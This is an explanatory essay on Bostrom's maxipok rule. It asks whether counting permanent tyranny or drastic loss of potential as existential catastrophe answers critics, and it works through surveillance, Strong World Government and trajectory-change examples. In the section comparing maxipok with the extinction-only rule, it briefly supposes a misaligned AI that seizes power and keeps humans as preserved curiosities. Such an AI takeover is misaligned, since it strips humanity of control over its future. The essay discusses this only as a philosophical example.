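# Counting permanent curtailment as existential catastrophe in defense of survival-first rules

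## The maxipok rule and what it counts as failure

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for altruists who want to help humankind as a whole, without favoring their own country or generation. Under this rule, they should give priority to maximizing the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. The name is short for the rule itself, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) states in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome.'" Bostrom counts a future as OK if no existential catastrophe happens in it.

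What maxipok permits depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. If only human extinction counted, following the rule would mean accepting almost any loss of freedom or happiness, however lasting, for slightly better odds that humanity survives. Critics have accused maxipok of licensing such trades. Its defenders reply that a permanent and drastic loss of freedom or value is itself an existential catastrophe, so anyone who follows the rule already has reason to avoid it. Judging this reply requires knowing why Bostrom wanted such a rule and what he counted as failure.

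### Expected value and the size of the future

The case for maxipok rests on expected value, a standard way of comparing gambles. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also defines expected utility as a weighted average. Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. The first is certain to save 100 lives. The second has a one-in-ten chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second project's expected value is 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200 lives, twice that of the first, so a charity that maximizes expected value funds the second project even though it will probably save nobody.

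Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the human future assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred million. The numbers are much larger if humanity spreads beyond Earth or if minds can run on computers, and one of his lower bounds is 10⁵² lives. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and the third was far larger than the difference between the first and the second, because only the third wipes out all the history that could have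 followed. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he offers maxipok as a useful way of doing so.

For the arithmetic, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive worth, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. One can reject these premises, or grant them and dispute the sums, as Thorstad (2023) does in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would have to hold its risk of extinction to roughly one or two in a million per century, for ten million centuries. Many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) put the risk in this century alone at fifteen to twenty percent. A seemingly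 tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

Maxipok also omits half of the expected-value calculation that motivates it. Expected value depends on both how likely each future is and how good it would be, but maxipok considers only the probability that the future will be good enough to count as OK. If every OK outcome were worth 100 units and every other outcome were worth nothing, the two rules would always agree, because expected value would be 100 times the probability of an OK outcome. They can disagree if some OK outcomes are better than others, or if some of the remaining outcomes are worse than others.

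### Four ways to fail

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development." Philosophers disagree about how to measure "potential," but it roughly means how good the future could be. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) adapts this definition to describe the catastrophe itself rather than the risk of one, and calls Bostrom's version probably the most cited. She treats the best-known alternative, "destruction of humanity's longterm potential," as essentially equivalent. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed it, doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction would also destroy that potential.

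The definition is based on a grid of scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person to all, or almost all, future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing, and "crushing" covers a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life as well as death. Existential risks are those whose harm is crushing and falls on all, or almost all, future generations.

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes based on what he calls technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

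*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out prematurely, before it reaches that point, for instance in a nuclear war that leaves no survivors. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then perishes in the heat death of the universe.

In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilization might collapse and not recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off. His example of leveling off is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he adds in a note that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation could make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Permanent stagnation doesn't require anyone to be miserable. A free and contented farming society that lasted until the sun made Earth uninhabitable would also count, because of everything it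 could never go on to do.

*Flawed realization* is the class that bears most directly on the quality of the future. Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that Bostrom calls "dismally and irremediably flawed." A flaw is dismal if it allows "but a small part of the value" that humanity could otherwise have realized, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later. His leading example is a world in which machines replace biological intelligence and have no conscious experience. That world might be very rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He also includes, for example, a future full of minds far less happy than they could have been, and futures that begin splendidly but whose initial arrangements doom them to decay.

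In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class for completeness and thinks people alive now can do little about it beyond making sure that humanity reaches maturity in good shape.

The first two classes are descriptive. Deciding whether humanity has died out, or has stopped short of some level of technology, requires no theory of what makes a future good. The last two require a judgment about value, as Bostrom acknowledges, and they test the size of a loss separately from its duration. A tyranny that does terrible harm may still be remediable if it falls after a century, and a slight decline is not dismal even if it lasts forever.

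### Maxipok and the extinction-only rule

A narrower rule would require only survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026), which argues against maxipok, formulates such a rule, called Max-PS, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives. MacAskill and Assadi do not recommend this rule. They think it follows if the effects of everything short of extinction, including world wars and global dictatorships, eventually wash out, and they reject that assumption. A plainer name for Max-PS is "the extinction-only rule."

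Maxipok and the extinction-only rule can favor different policies. In a hypothetical choice between two policies, the first carries a 2 percent chance of extinction and no other threat to the long-term future. The second lowers the chance of extinction to 1 percent but adds a 10 percent chance that a totalitarian regime permanently takes over the world and leaves nearly everyone in misery. The extinction-only rule favors the second policy because it raises the chance that civilization survives from 98 to 99 percent. Maxipok favors the first because it gives a 98 percent chance of an OK outcome, compared with 89 percent under the second.

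Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone and finds this too narrow. The definition excludes several outcomes that worry people who study these risks, in which people live on but which would be about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilization never returning. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently and massively cut the number of people Earth can support.

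Both rules allow "humanity" to include more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. In his view, it might be a very good outcome if people's descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, and permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves agrees that the species boundary does not matter in itself. She argues that what matters from an impartial point of view is that humans are intelligent and have a high capacity for well-being, so a successor with those properties could take their place without catastrophe.

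The extinction-only rule is, if anything, less restrictive about who carries civilization on. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if artificial intelligence took over and every human died, human-originating civilization would still not have ended, so the rule would give no reason to work on aligning AI systems with human aims. Maxipok can give a reason, because the outcome would be a flawed realization if the machines felt nothing or built a future with almost nothing of value in it. The two rules also diverge in cases where people survive. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a misaligned AI that takes power, creates a nearly worthless future and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have preserved the giant panda. Maxipok counts this outcome as failure even though civilization continues.

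The word "survival" can leave it unclear which rule a writer means. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) uses "Surviving" to mean avoiding anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value, whether or not humans die out. Someone who says that survival comes first may therefore be defending maxipok, in which case an objection to the extinction-only rule would not apply to their position.

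### Lasting curtailment in the 2002 definition

Bostrom's definition of existential risk included permanent curtailment from the start; he didn't add it after critics noticed what a pure survival rule would permit. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper that introduced the concept, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Maxipok appears near the end of the same paper in almost its later wording, with "existential disaster" where the 2013 version has "existential catastrophe."

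In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divides risks into endurable ones, from which the victims can recover or with which they can cope, and terminal ones, which either annihilate the victims or cripple them permanently. His examples of terminal outcomes already include the loss of liberty. He lists death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is a terminal risk on a global scale.

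Bostrom's early classification divides disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop to a much higher level. One example is a world government run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement and kept stable by surveillance or mind control, which Bostrom compares to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In a shriek, an advanced civilization does arise but realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. His examples include a "repressive totalitarian global regime." Whimpers are slow, irrevocable declines in the things people value.

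In the same paper, Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classifies it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. So from the beginning, the definition included tyranny only if it was permanent and deprived humanity of most of what it could have become.

By 2013 Bostrom had replaced the old labels with the four classes and remarked that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. That focus may be why maxipok so often looks like a rule about survival. Its defenders can fairly say that they did not broaden the definition of existential catastrophe to escape objections. Whether the definition is the right one is harder to settle. It may answer only the counterexamples in which the loss is both permanent and enormous. If it is widened to cover every loss the critics care about, maxipok may no longer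 be distinct from expected value maximization.

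## How the broad definition answers the charge of trading freedom for survival

Suppose a world government could watch everyone at all times and stop anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction. Extinction would become less likely, so a rule that puts survival first seems to require supporting that government, whatever it did to people's freedom.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes how such a system might work and why people might want it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Threatening punishment wouldn't be enough to protect such a world. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, a population of eight billion would include eight thousand such people, and the authorities would have to catch every one of them in time. Everyone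 in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" therefore wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total. Every country might have to join, because one that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, could shelter someone planning to release a pandemic that would kill billions.

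An objector can grant that the surveillance system works and that the people running it mean well. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, more than ten thousand for every person alive today. The liberty of everyone now living looks small by comparison. The same arithmetic would justify keeping the surveillance forever if switching it off would raise the risk of extinction even slightly.

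### The reply in six steps

This is a serious objection to the extinction-only rule. Maxipok's defenders argue that it misses their own rule:

1. Maxipok tells people to maximize the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs.
2. The permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives.
3. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, and that held the future to a small part of its possible value, would permanently and drastically destroy that potential.
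4. So under maxipok such a tyranny is a failure, just as extinction is.
5. A surveillance regime that lowers the risk of extinction may raise the risk of such a tyranny.
6. So maxipok supports the regime only if it lowers the combined probability of extinction, permanent tyranny and every other existential catastrophe.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the rule and the definition. Premise 3 has support on both sides of the debate. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats a lasting global totalitarian regime as an example of what Toby Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia." Ord classes this as an existential risk because future generations would lose the possibility of a good future. MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, but they also accept that a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes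 would be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 is conditional, though. It applies only to a tyranny that is both inescapable and ruinous, and does not include an estimate of how likely one is. Premise 5 is an empirical claim, and its importance depends on the size of the increase.

### A worked case

A hypothetical world faces a 10 percent risk of extinction. If humanity survives, it has a good future, worth 1. Extinction is worth 0. A surveillance regime would cut the risk to 2 percent, but if humanity survived under it, there would be a 30 percent chance of permanent tyranny, worth 0.1.

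With the regime, the probability of an OK outcome is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686. The expected value is slightly higher, at 0.686 + (0.98 × 0.30 × 0.1) ≈ 0.715, because tyranny is assigned a value of 0.1. The table also gives the results for a 5 percent chance of tyranny.

| | Chance of survival | Chance of an OK outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 90% | 90% | 0.900 |
| Regime, 30% chance of tyranny | 98% | 68.6% | 0.715 |
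| Regime, 5% chance of tyranny | 98% | 93.1% | 0.936 |

The extinction-only rule counts only the first column, so it favors the regime in both versions and would do so even if tyranny were certain. Maxipok and expected value both reject the regime at a 30 percent chance of tyranny and accept it at 5 percent.

Let *e* be the risk of extinction without the regime, *r* the risk with it, and *t* the chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survives under the regime. Maxipok favors the regime when (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) is greater than 1 − *e*, or equivalently when *t* is less than (*e* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). Here that threshold is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2 percent. The threshold for maximizing expected value is slightly higher, about 9.1 percent, because that calculation assigns some value to survival under tyranny.

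The reply therefore turns a moral objection into a question about probabilities. Maxipok already counts permanent tyranny as no better than extinction, so pointing out that such tyranny would be terrible doesn't show that maxipok would justify the panopticon. A critic has to argue about how much the panopticon would reduce the risk of extinction and how likely it would be to end in permanent tyranny. The objection that a rule ignores severe and permanent losses of freedom still applies to the extinction-only rule, but no longer to maxipok.

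This won't satisfy someone who thinks that basic liberties should never be traded, whatever the odds. In the 5 percent version, following maxipok means accepting constant surveillance of everyone now alive, plus a 4.9 percent chance that their descendants never get free, in return for cutting the risk of extinction by eight percentage points. The temporary surveillance counts in the calculation only if it affects the chance of catastrophe.

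A problem also arises if the tyranny would be worse than extinction, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raises. Suppose permanent tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, so that its value is −1. With a 5 percent chance of tyranny, the regime's expected value falls to 0.931 − 0.049 = 0.882, which is less than the 0.900 available without it. Maxipok still recommends the regime, because it counts tyranny and extinction as equal failures. In such a case, even though the tyranny is permanent and drastic, the objector can rightly complain that maxipok gives too little weight to a loss it recognizes.

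### Disputing the probabilities

Estimates of the chance of permanent tyranny are largely guesswork. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, but he admits that he is guessing at a complex question. His figure doesn't belong in the last row of the table, because it isn't conditional on anyone setting up a surveillance regime, and a tyranny that lasted a thousand years might still fall.

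Caplan also makes a claim more relevant to this case, warning that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily pave the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. If he is right, tyranny is more likely with such a government than it is overall. In the worked case, the chance of tyranny under the regime only has to exceed 8.2 percent for maxipok to rule it out.

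*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on Bostrom's 2019 paper, makes a similar case against worldwide surveillance. It argues that the best form of surveillance would be both global and democratic, but that this would be very hard to achieve. Without democratic control, surveillance would be more likely to lead to totalitarianism, possibly permanent, and without global reach it would be less effective. The essay adds that undemocratic surveillance would be bad in itself. The first two problems can count under maxipok, but the third counts only if the harm is lasting and drastic.

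The regime might also do less to prevent extinction than its supporters hope. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to develop advanced weapons and artificial intelligence and to suppress technologies that might threaten it. Some of the suppressed technologies could have been the best defenses against other dangers. The essay concludes that such a state would probably increase existential risk overall. In the worked case, if the regime cut the risk of extinction only to 6 percent, even a 5 percent chance of tyranny would be too much, because the probability of an OK outcome would be 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893, just below the 0.90 available without the regime.

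The essay defends political liberty, but it judges the surveillance state by its effect on existential risk, as maxipok does. Someone can therefore follow maxipok and still oppose the surveillance state, but on these grounds their opposition depends on estimates of that risk. If better evidence showed that the surveillance state was safe and effective, they would have to support it.

### What Bostrom says about global monitoring

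Bostrom made the defenders' argument in the 2013 paper that states maxipok. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that makes it easy to cause extremely widespread harm, with no feasible, effective defense against it. He warns that if people keep drawing without global coordination, surveillance or restrictions on dangerous information, they may eventually draw a black ball.

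In note 28 he cautions that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world population continually, or to censor hazardous information indefinitely, would create "its own very significant existential risks," at least without adequate safeguards. His examples are permanent stagnation and flawed realization under a repressive totalitarian regime. Here he briefly applies steps 3 to 5 of the argument to a measure that his own reasoning had just made attractive.

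Elsewhere in the paper he gives a second reason for caution, which applies even to temporary losses of freedom. People could exploit speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on the civil liberties "that keep societies free and sane." The result could easily be a net increase in existential risk. Maxipok is therefore a reason to oppose even a short-lived crackdown if it makes a society less able to avoid catastrophe. This protects freedom only indirectly, and the protection would disappear if a restriction made catastrophe less likely.

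The 2019 paper is less clear-cut. Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology or special interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress," because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. These warnings come close to note 28, but in discussing the downsides he presents totalitarianism as a risk to weigh against the benefits of surveillance and doesn't class it as an existential catastrophe. He thinks some increase in the risk might be worth accepting but reaches no verdict on the overall balance.

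He also argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm conditions might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism by preempting a more dangerous project that someone would otherwise start during a crisis. The worked case leaves this out. To include it, we should compare the regime with a world that already faces some risk of tyranny. If the world without the regime has a 4 percent chance of permanent tyranny should it avoid extinction, its chance of an OK outcome is 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864. Under maxipok, the regime would then be acceptable with up to about an 11.8 percent chance of tyranny, compared with 8.2 percent before.

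The two papers differ partly because they consider different disasters. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom deliberately sets a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. "Civilizational devastation" covers anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so preventing them wouldn't necessarily raise the probability of an OK outcome.

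Maxipok might therefore be less favorable to surveillance than an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose a disaster is about to kill 1.2 billion people, after which humanity would fully recover. A surveillance regime would certainly prevent the disaster but would add a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Following maxipok would mean rejecting the regime and letting over a billion people die to protect the freedom of future generations. Many people would find that hard to accept, but the original charge was the opposite, that maxipok trades freedom for survival.

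### Beckstead's challenge

The reply took a more general form in an exchange in May 2013. In his doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead argued that what matters most in expectation is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. The same month, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), he asked whether Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk favored this over other ways of improving that trajectory.

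Beckstead distinguishes the immediate benefits of doing good, such as curing a child's blindness, from speeding up development and from trajectory changes, which alter where development leads. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly sped up development. The framers of the US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote became hard to change once people had built a political system around it. Social norms, values and political systems today might have similarly lasting effects on the far future, for better or worse. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, but Beckstead's challenge concerns the less extreme ones.

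He grants that Bostrom has arguments for ranking existential risk above immediate benefits and faster development, but finds none for ranking it above other trajectory changes. Although avoiding extinction would certainly do more good than making the future a millionth better, the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where effort will do the most good. The choice also depends on how much difference the effort would make. Suppose a good future is worth 1, and one project would certainly make it a millionth better while another would lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. If survival is otherwise almost certain, the first project adds about ten times as much expected value, even though it addresses a far smaller problem.

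Beckstead therefore proposed replacing the priority on existential risk with one on improving the development trajectory. He thought this was strictly more plausible, though less focused. He also thought it favored broad efforts, such as improving education, science or the political system, because the best trajectory changes are often hard to predict.

### Bostrom's answer

Beckstead sent the post to Bostrom before publishing it and printed his reply at the end. Bostrom first argued that making a principle more cautious does not always make it better. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best" or "maximize expected good." Such a principle would be almost impossible to refute but would give no guidance about what to do, a result he called "perfect sterility." He argued that people have to look at the world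 as well as at their concepts to get a useful principle.

This is a fair defense of having a rule that might sometimes be wrong. It's less effective against Beckstead's actual proposal, because advising people to concentrate on lasting changes in direction, rather than on immediate benefits or faster development, is still much more specific than "do what is best."

Bostrom then used the argument from note 28, writing that many trajectory changes already fall under existential catastrophe: "Becoming permanently locked into some radically suboptimal state is an xrisk." Examples include a world tyranny that can't be removed and a permanent set of values that leaves the future with almost nothing worth having. Someone working to prevent either outcome is already following maxipok. Bostrom also pointed out that the rule doesn't require direct measures such as asteroid defense, so a campaign for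 better education or stronger democratic institutions could qualify if it lowered the total risk.

He was careful to write "many" trajectory changes, not all. He said the concept of existential risk works best when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many roughly equally likely futures varied continuously in quality, the concept would be less useful and people would need "a more complicated calculation." He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible path.

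Bostrom also conceded that a fuller analysis should include effects that the simple concept leaves out. It is obviously important to make futures of negative value less likely, such as a tyranny worse than extinction. Small changes in global values and the ability to coordinate might also change the value of the long-term future by degrees. He suggested that one promising goal was a civilization that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well and to find widely acceptable compromises where it couldn't.

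Beckstead agreed that much depended on whether surviving civilizations tend to end up close to the best possible outcome. But he argued that unless maxipok's defenders could be highly confident that civilizations do, the size of the future alone couldn't show that reducing existential risk mattered more than other trajectory changes.

The two men disagreed more about lasting changes well short of tyranny than about tyranny itself. Both accepted that a permanent and radically worse future was worth great effort to avoid. Beckstead's objection still applies when a loss is permanent but most of the future's value remains, for example if a world government made civilization slightly less free and slightly worse forever.

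## Permanent losses too small to count

The main counterexample in *Beyond Existential Risk* is a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 percent chance that this will happen this century. Governments could cut that risk to zero by forming a strong world government. But doing so would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control over citizens, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at every future time.

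If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value without the world government is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With the government, humanity is certain to survive, but the future is worth only 0.95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 percent. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, which published the paper, describes the result as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse."

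The reply to the panopticon objection doesn't work here, because the loss is permanent but leaves 95 percent of the future's value. Greaves considers definitions on which a catastrophe must remove "a large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests this could mean 90 percent or, just as reasonably, 50 percent. Forming the world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, a loss of about 4 percent.

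Looser definitions of existential catastrophe don't help much either. In the online discussion *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant guesses that most people take the term to mean losing the vast majority of humanity's potential, perhaps 90 percent or more, and quotes Toby Ord's remark that after any such catastrophe "very little remains." Another participant finds it odd to exclude a 40 percent loss. Even the most inclusive definition in the discussion, which requires a loss of at least 10 percent, excludes Strong World Government. Defenders could lower the threshold further, but they would risk turning maxipok into expected value maximization.

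A 5 percent loss accepted to remove a risk of extinction is large because it never ends. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how much value humanity achieves at each moment. That area is the curve's average height times its length, so lowering the whole curve by 5 percent removes 5 percent of all future value, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, this is equivalent to losing 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, five times as many as removing a 1 percent risk of extinction saves in expectation. Bostrom used the size of the future to rank existential risk above other concerns, but it doesn't affect which side of this comparison is larger, because it multiplies both.

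Ord cautions that his framework measures only value and leaves out any part of morality unrelated to value, which may include personal freedom. The 5 percent in Strong World Government therefore measures only how much worse the future is because of the loss of freedom and diversity. It doesn't account for the view that basic liberties should never be traded.

MacAskill uses Ord's two factors, average value and length, to explain why a rule about drastic losses misses cases like this one. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he argues that the length of the future is plausibly close to all-or-nothing, with humanity either dying out within about a thousand years or lasting for billions. Its average value, however, could be anywhere between the best and the worst possible. Focusing on drastic changes therefore makes sense for length but not for average value.

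### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To identify what maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. They compare the action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. *P* is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and *K* is the average value of the future if none does. If every catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*, and the action improves on the baseline by

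Px × Kx − Pb × Kb.

Subtracting Px × Kb and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but allows the terms to be regrouped as

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs. For Strong World Government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, matching the fall from 0.99 to 0.95, but someone who follows maxipok acts only on the +0.01.

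The boundary between the two parts is slightly arbitrary, because an action that changes both *P* and *K* has a small joint effect that could be counted in either part. Here that effect is 0.01 × −0.05 = −0.0005, which MacAskill and Assadi's formula includes in the trajectory impact. Counting it in the other part would give +0.0095 and −0.0495, with the same total.

Ignoring trajectory impact can also mean missing opportunities to do good. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a similar model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance of "Surviving" this century times the value of "Flourishing" if we do. They argue that improving Flourishing is about as high a priority as improving Surviving. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving future would on average achieve a tenth of the best feasible value. The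 expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, and so would raising the average value of a surviving future from 0.1 to 0.125. If the second improvement left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, it would count for nothing under maxipok.

### How much loss safety is worth

Maxipok's critics can't simply refuse to trade the quality of the future for survival. Their own formula justifies some large sacrifices. Suppose an action makes catastrophe less likely but permanently lowers the value of a surviving future by a fraction *d*, so that Kx = (1 − *d*) × Kb. It increases expected value if Px × (1 − *d*) × Kb is greater than Pb × Kb. Dividing both sides by Kb and rearranging gives

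*d* < 1 − Pb/Px.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action | Chance with it | Largest permanent loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 94% | 100% | 6% |
| 50% | 51% | about 2% |
| 80% | 95% | about 16% |

In Strong World Government, the largest loss worth accepting is 1 percent, a fifth of the loss in the example. But if a world government would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 95 percent, people should accept a permanent loss of up to about 16 percent. The same authoritarian arrangements, with the same 5 percent loss, would then raise expected value from 0.80 to 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so anyone who maximizes expected value would have to support them.

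Other dangers don't change the result if they are independent of bioterrorism and the government doesn't affect them. Suppose humanity also faces a 20 percent risk from other sources. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 without the world government and 0.8 with it. The ratio is still 0.99, so the largest acceptable loss is still 1 percent.

Under maxipok, a permanent loss doesn't matter unless it is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If the cut-off were half the future's value, following maxipok would mean giving up 49 percent of that value forever to raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent. Expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.51.

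Defenders can question whether an actual world government would resemble the one in the example. The example weighs a permanent loss against a risk that lasts only one century. If bioterrorism instead posed a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, and only the world government could remove it, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. If nearly all the future's value lies beyond those six centuries, a permanent 5 percent loss would be worth accepting. Maxipok would then give the right answer, but it would have favored the government even if the danger had ended after one century.

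An authoritarian world government might also degenerate into permanent tyranny, and maxipok would reject it if the chance of this were above 1 percent. Some of the resistance to Strong World Government may come from this danger rather than from the 5 percent loss. But if the chance of tyranny were only 0.5 percent, maxipok would still favor the government, because the chance of an OK outcome would be 99.5 percent. Yet even if tyranny had zero value rather than negative value, the expected value with the government would be 0.995 × 0.95 ≈ 0.945, compared with 0.99 without the government.

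### Which modest losses could last

The example would matter less if modest permanent losses hardly ever occurred. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* finds it plausible that most possible lock-ins that would predictably move the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as splitting the universe equally between a civilization that would use its share well and one that wouldn't, but thinks the generalization could still guide many decisions, especially if maxipok is only a heuristic.

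A critic raised a similar challenge in the discussion of Beckstead's 2013 post, arguing that people in the distant future could change almost anything they disliked about their society, so today's political systems and religions would matter as little to them as the affairs of Old Kingdom Egypt do to us. A tyrannical constitution enforced by unbeatable technology would be an exception, but Bostrom's definition already covered it. The critic asked for examples of changes that society could never reverse, that were serious even compared with extinction, and that people today could influence as predictably as they could influence existential risk.

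Beckstead replied with some tentative examples of permanent losses that weren't drastic. In one, a market might allocate resources according to people's wealth early in the development of an advanced civilization. If the people who would use resources well were poorer than the rest, they would get a smaller share, and the future would be worse by some fraction. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the share of resources that people use well. If that share is 57 percent when it could have been 60, the future loses 5 percent of its value, the same loss as in Strong World Government.

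MacAskill and Assadi describe a similar possibility in space, where groups with different values might settle different territories in rough proportion to their power at the time. Slightly strengthening the groups with better values before settlement could slightly improve the expected value of the very long-term future. They note that this wouldn't count as reducing existential risk, because it wouldn't drastically change humanity's potential.

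Beckstead's next example was a constitution that is too hard to amend. Its rules inefficiently favor some classes of people over others, but changing them requires a large supermajority that reformers never win. A society with sophisticated technology could still be unable to fix such a flaw, because the people who benefit from the rules can block any change. Future people may disagree about what to modify, which the critic overlooks in assuming that they could modify anything they wished.

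Poor technical standards are a weaker example. The first widely used version of some hardware or software might be worse than a later alternative, yet switching might cost more than it was worth. Beckstead compared this to the United States keeping its customary units instead of adopting the metric system. He thought each standard could waste only an extremely small fraction of the future's value, though there might be many of them. The harm is also limited, because a society that can switch and chooses sensibly will do so once the benefit exceeds the cost. The loss from a bad standard therefore can't be much greater than the cost of replacing it. Nothing similar limits the harm from an unfair constitution, since the people who could change it may not be the ones it harms.

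Beckstead also agreed with a suggestion that changes in values could meet all the critic's conditions. If people's values shifted for the worse, they might not see the result as a problem and so wouldn't try to correct it. Still, he conceded that he had no quantitative arguments, and that a loss significant in comparison with extinction would probably be an existential catastrophe by definition.

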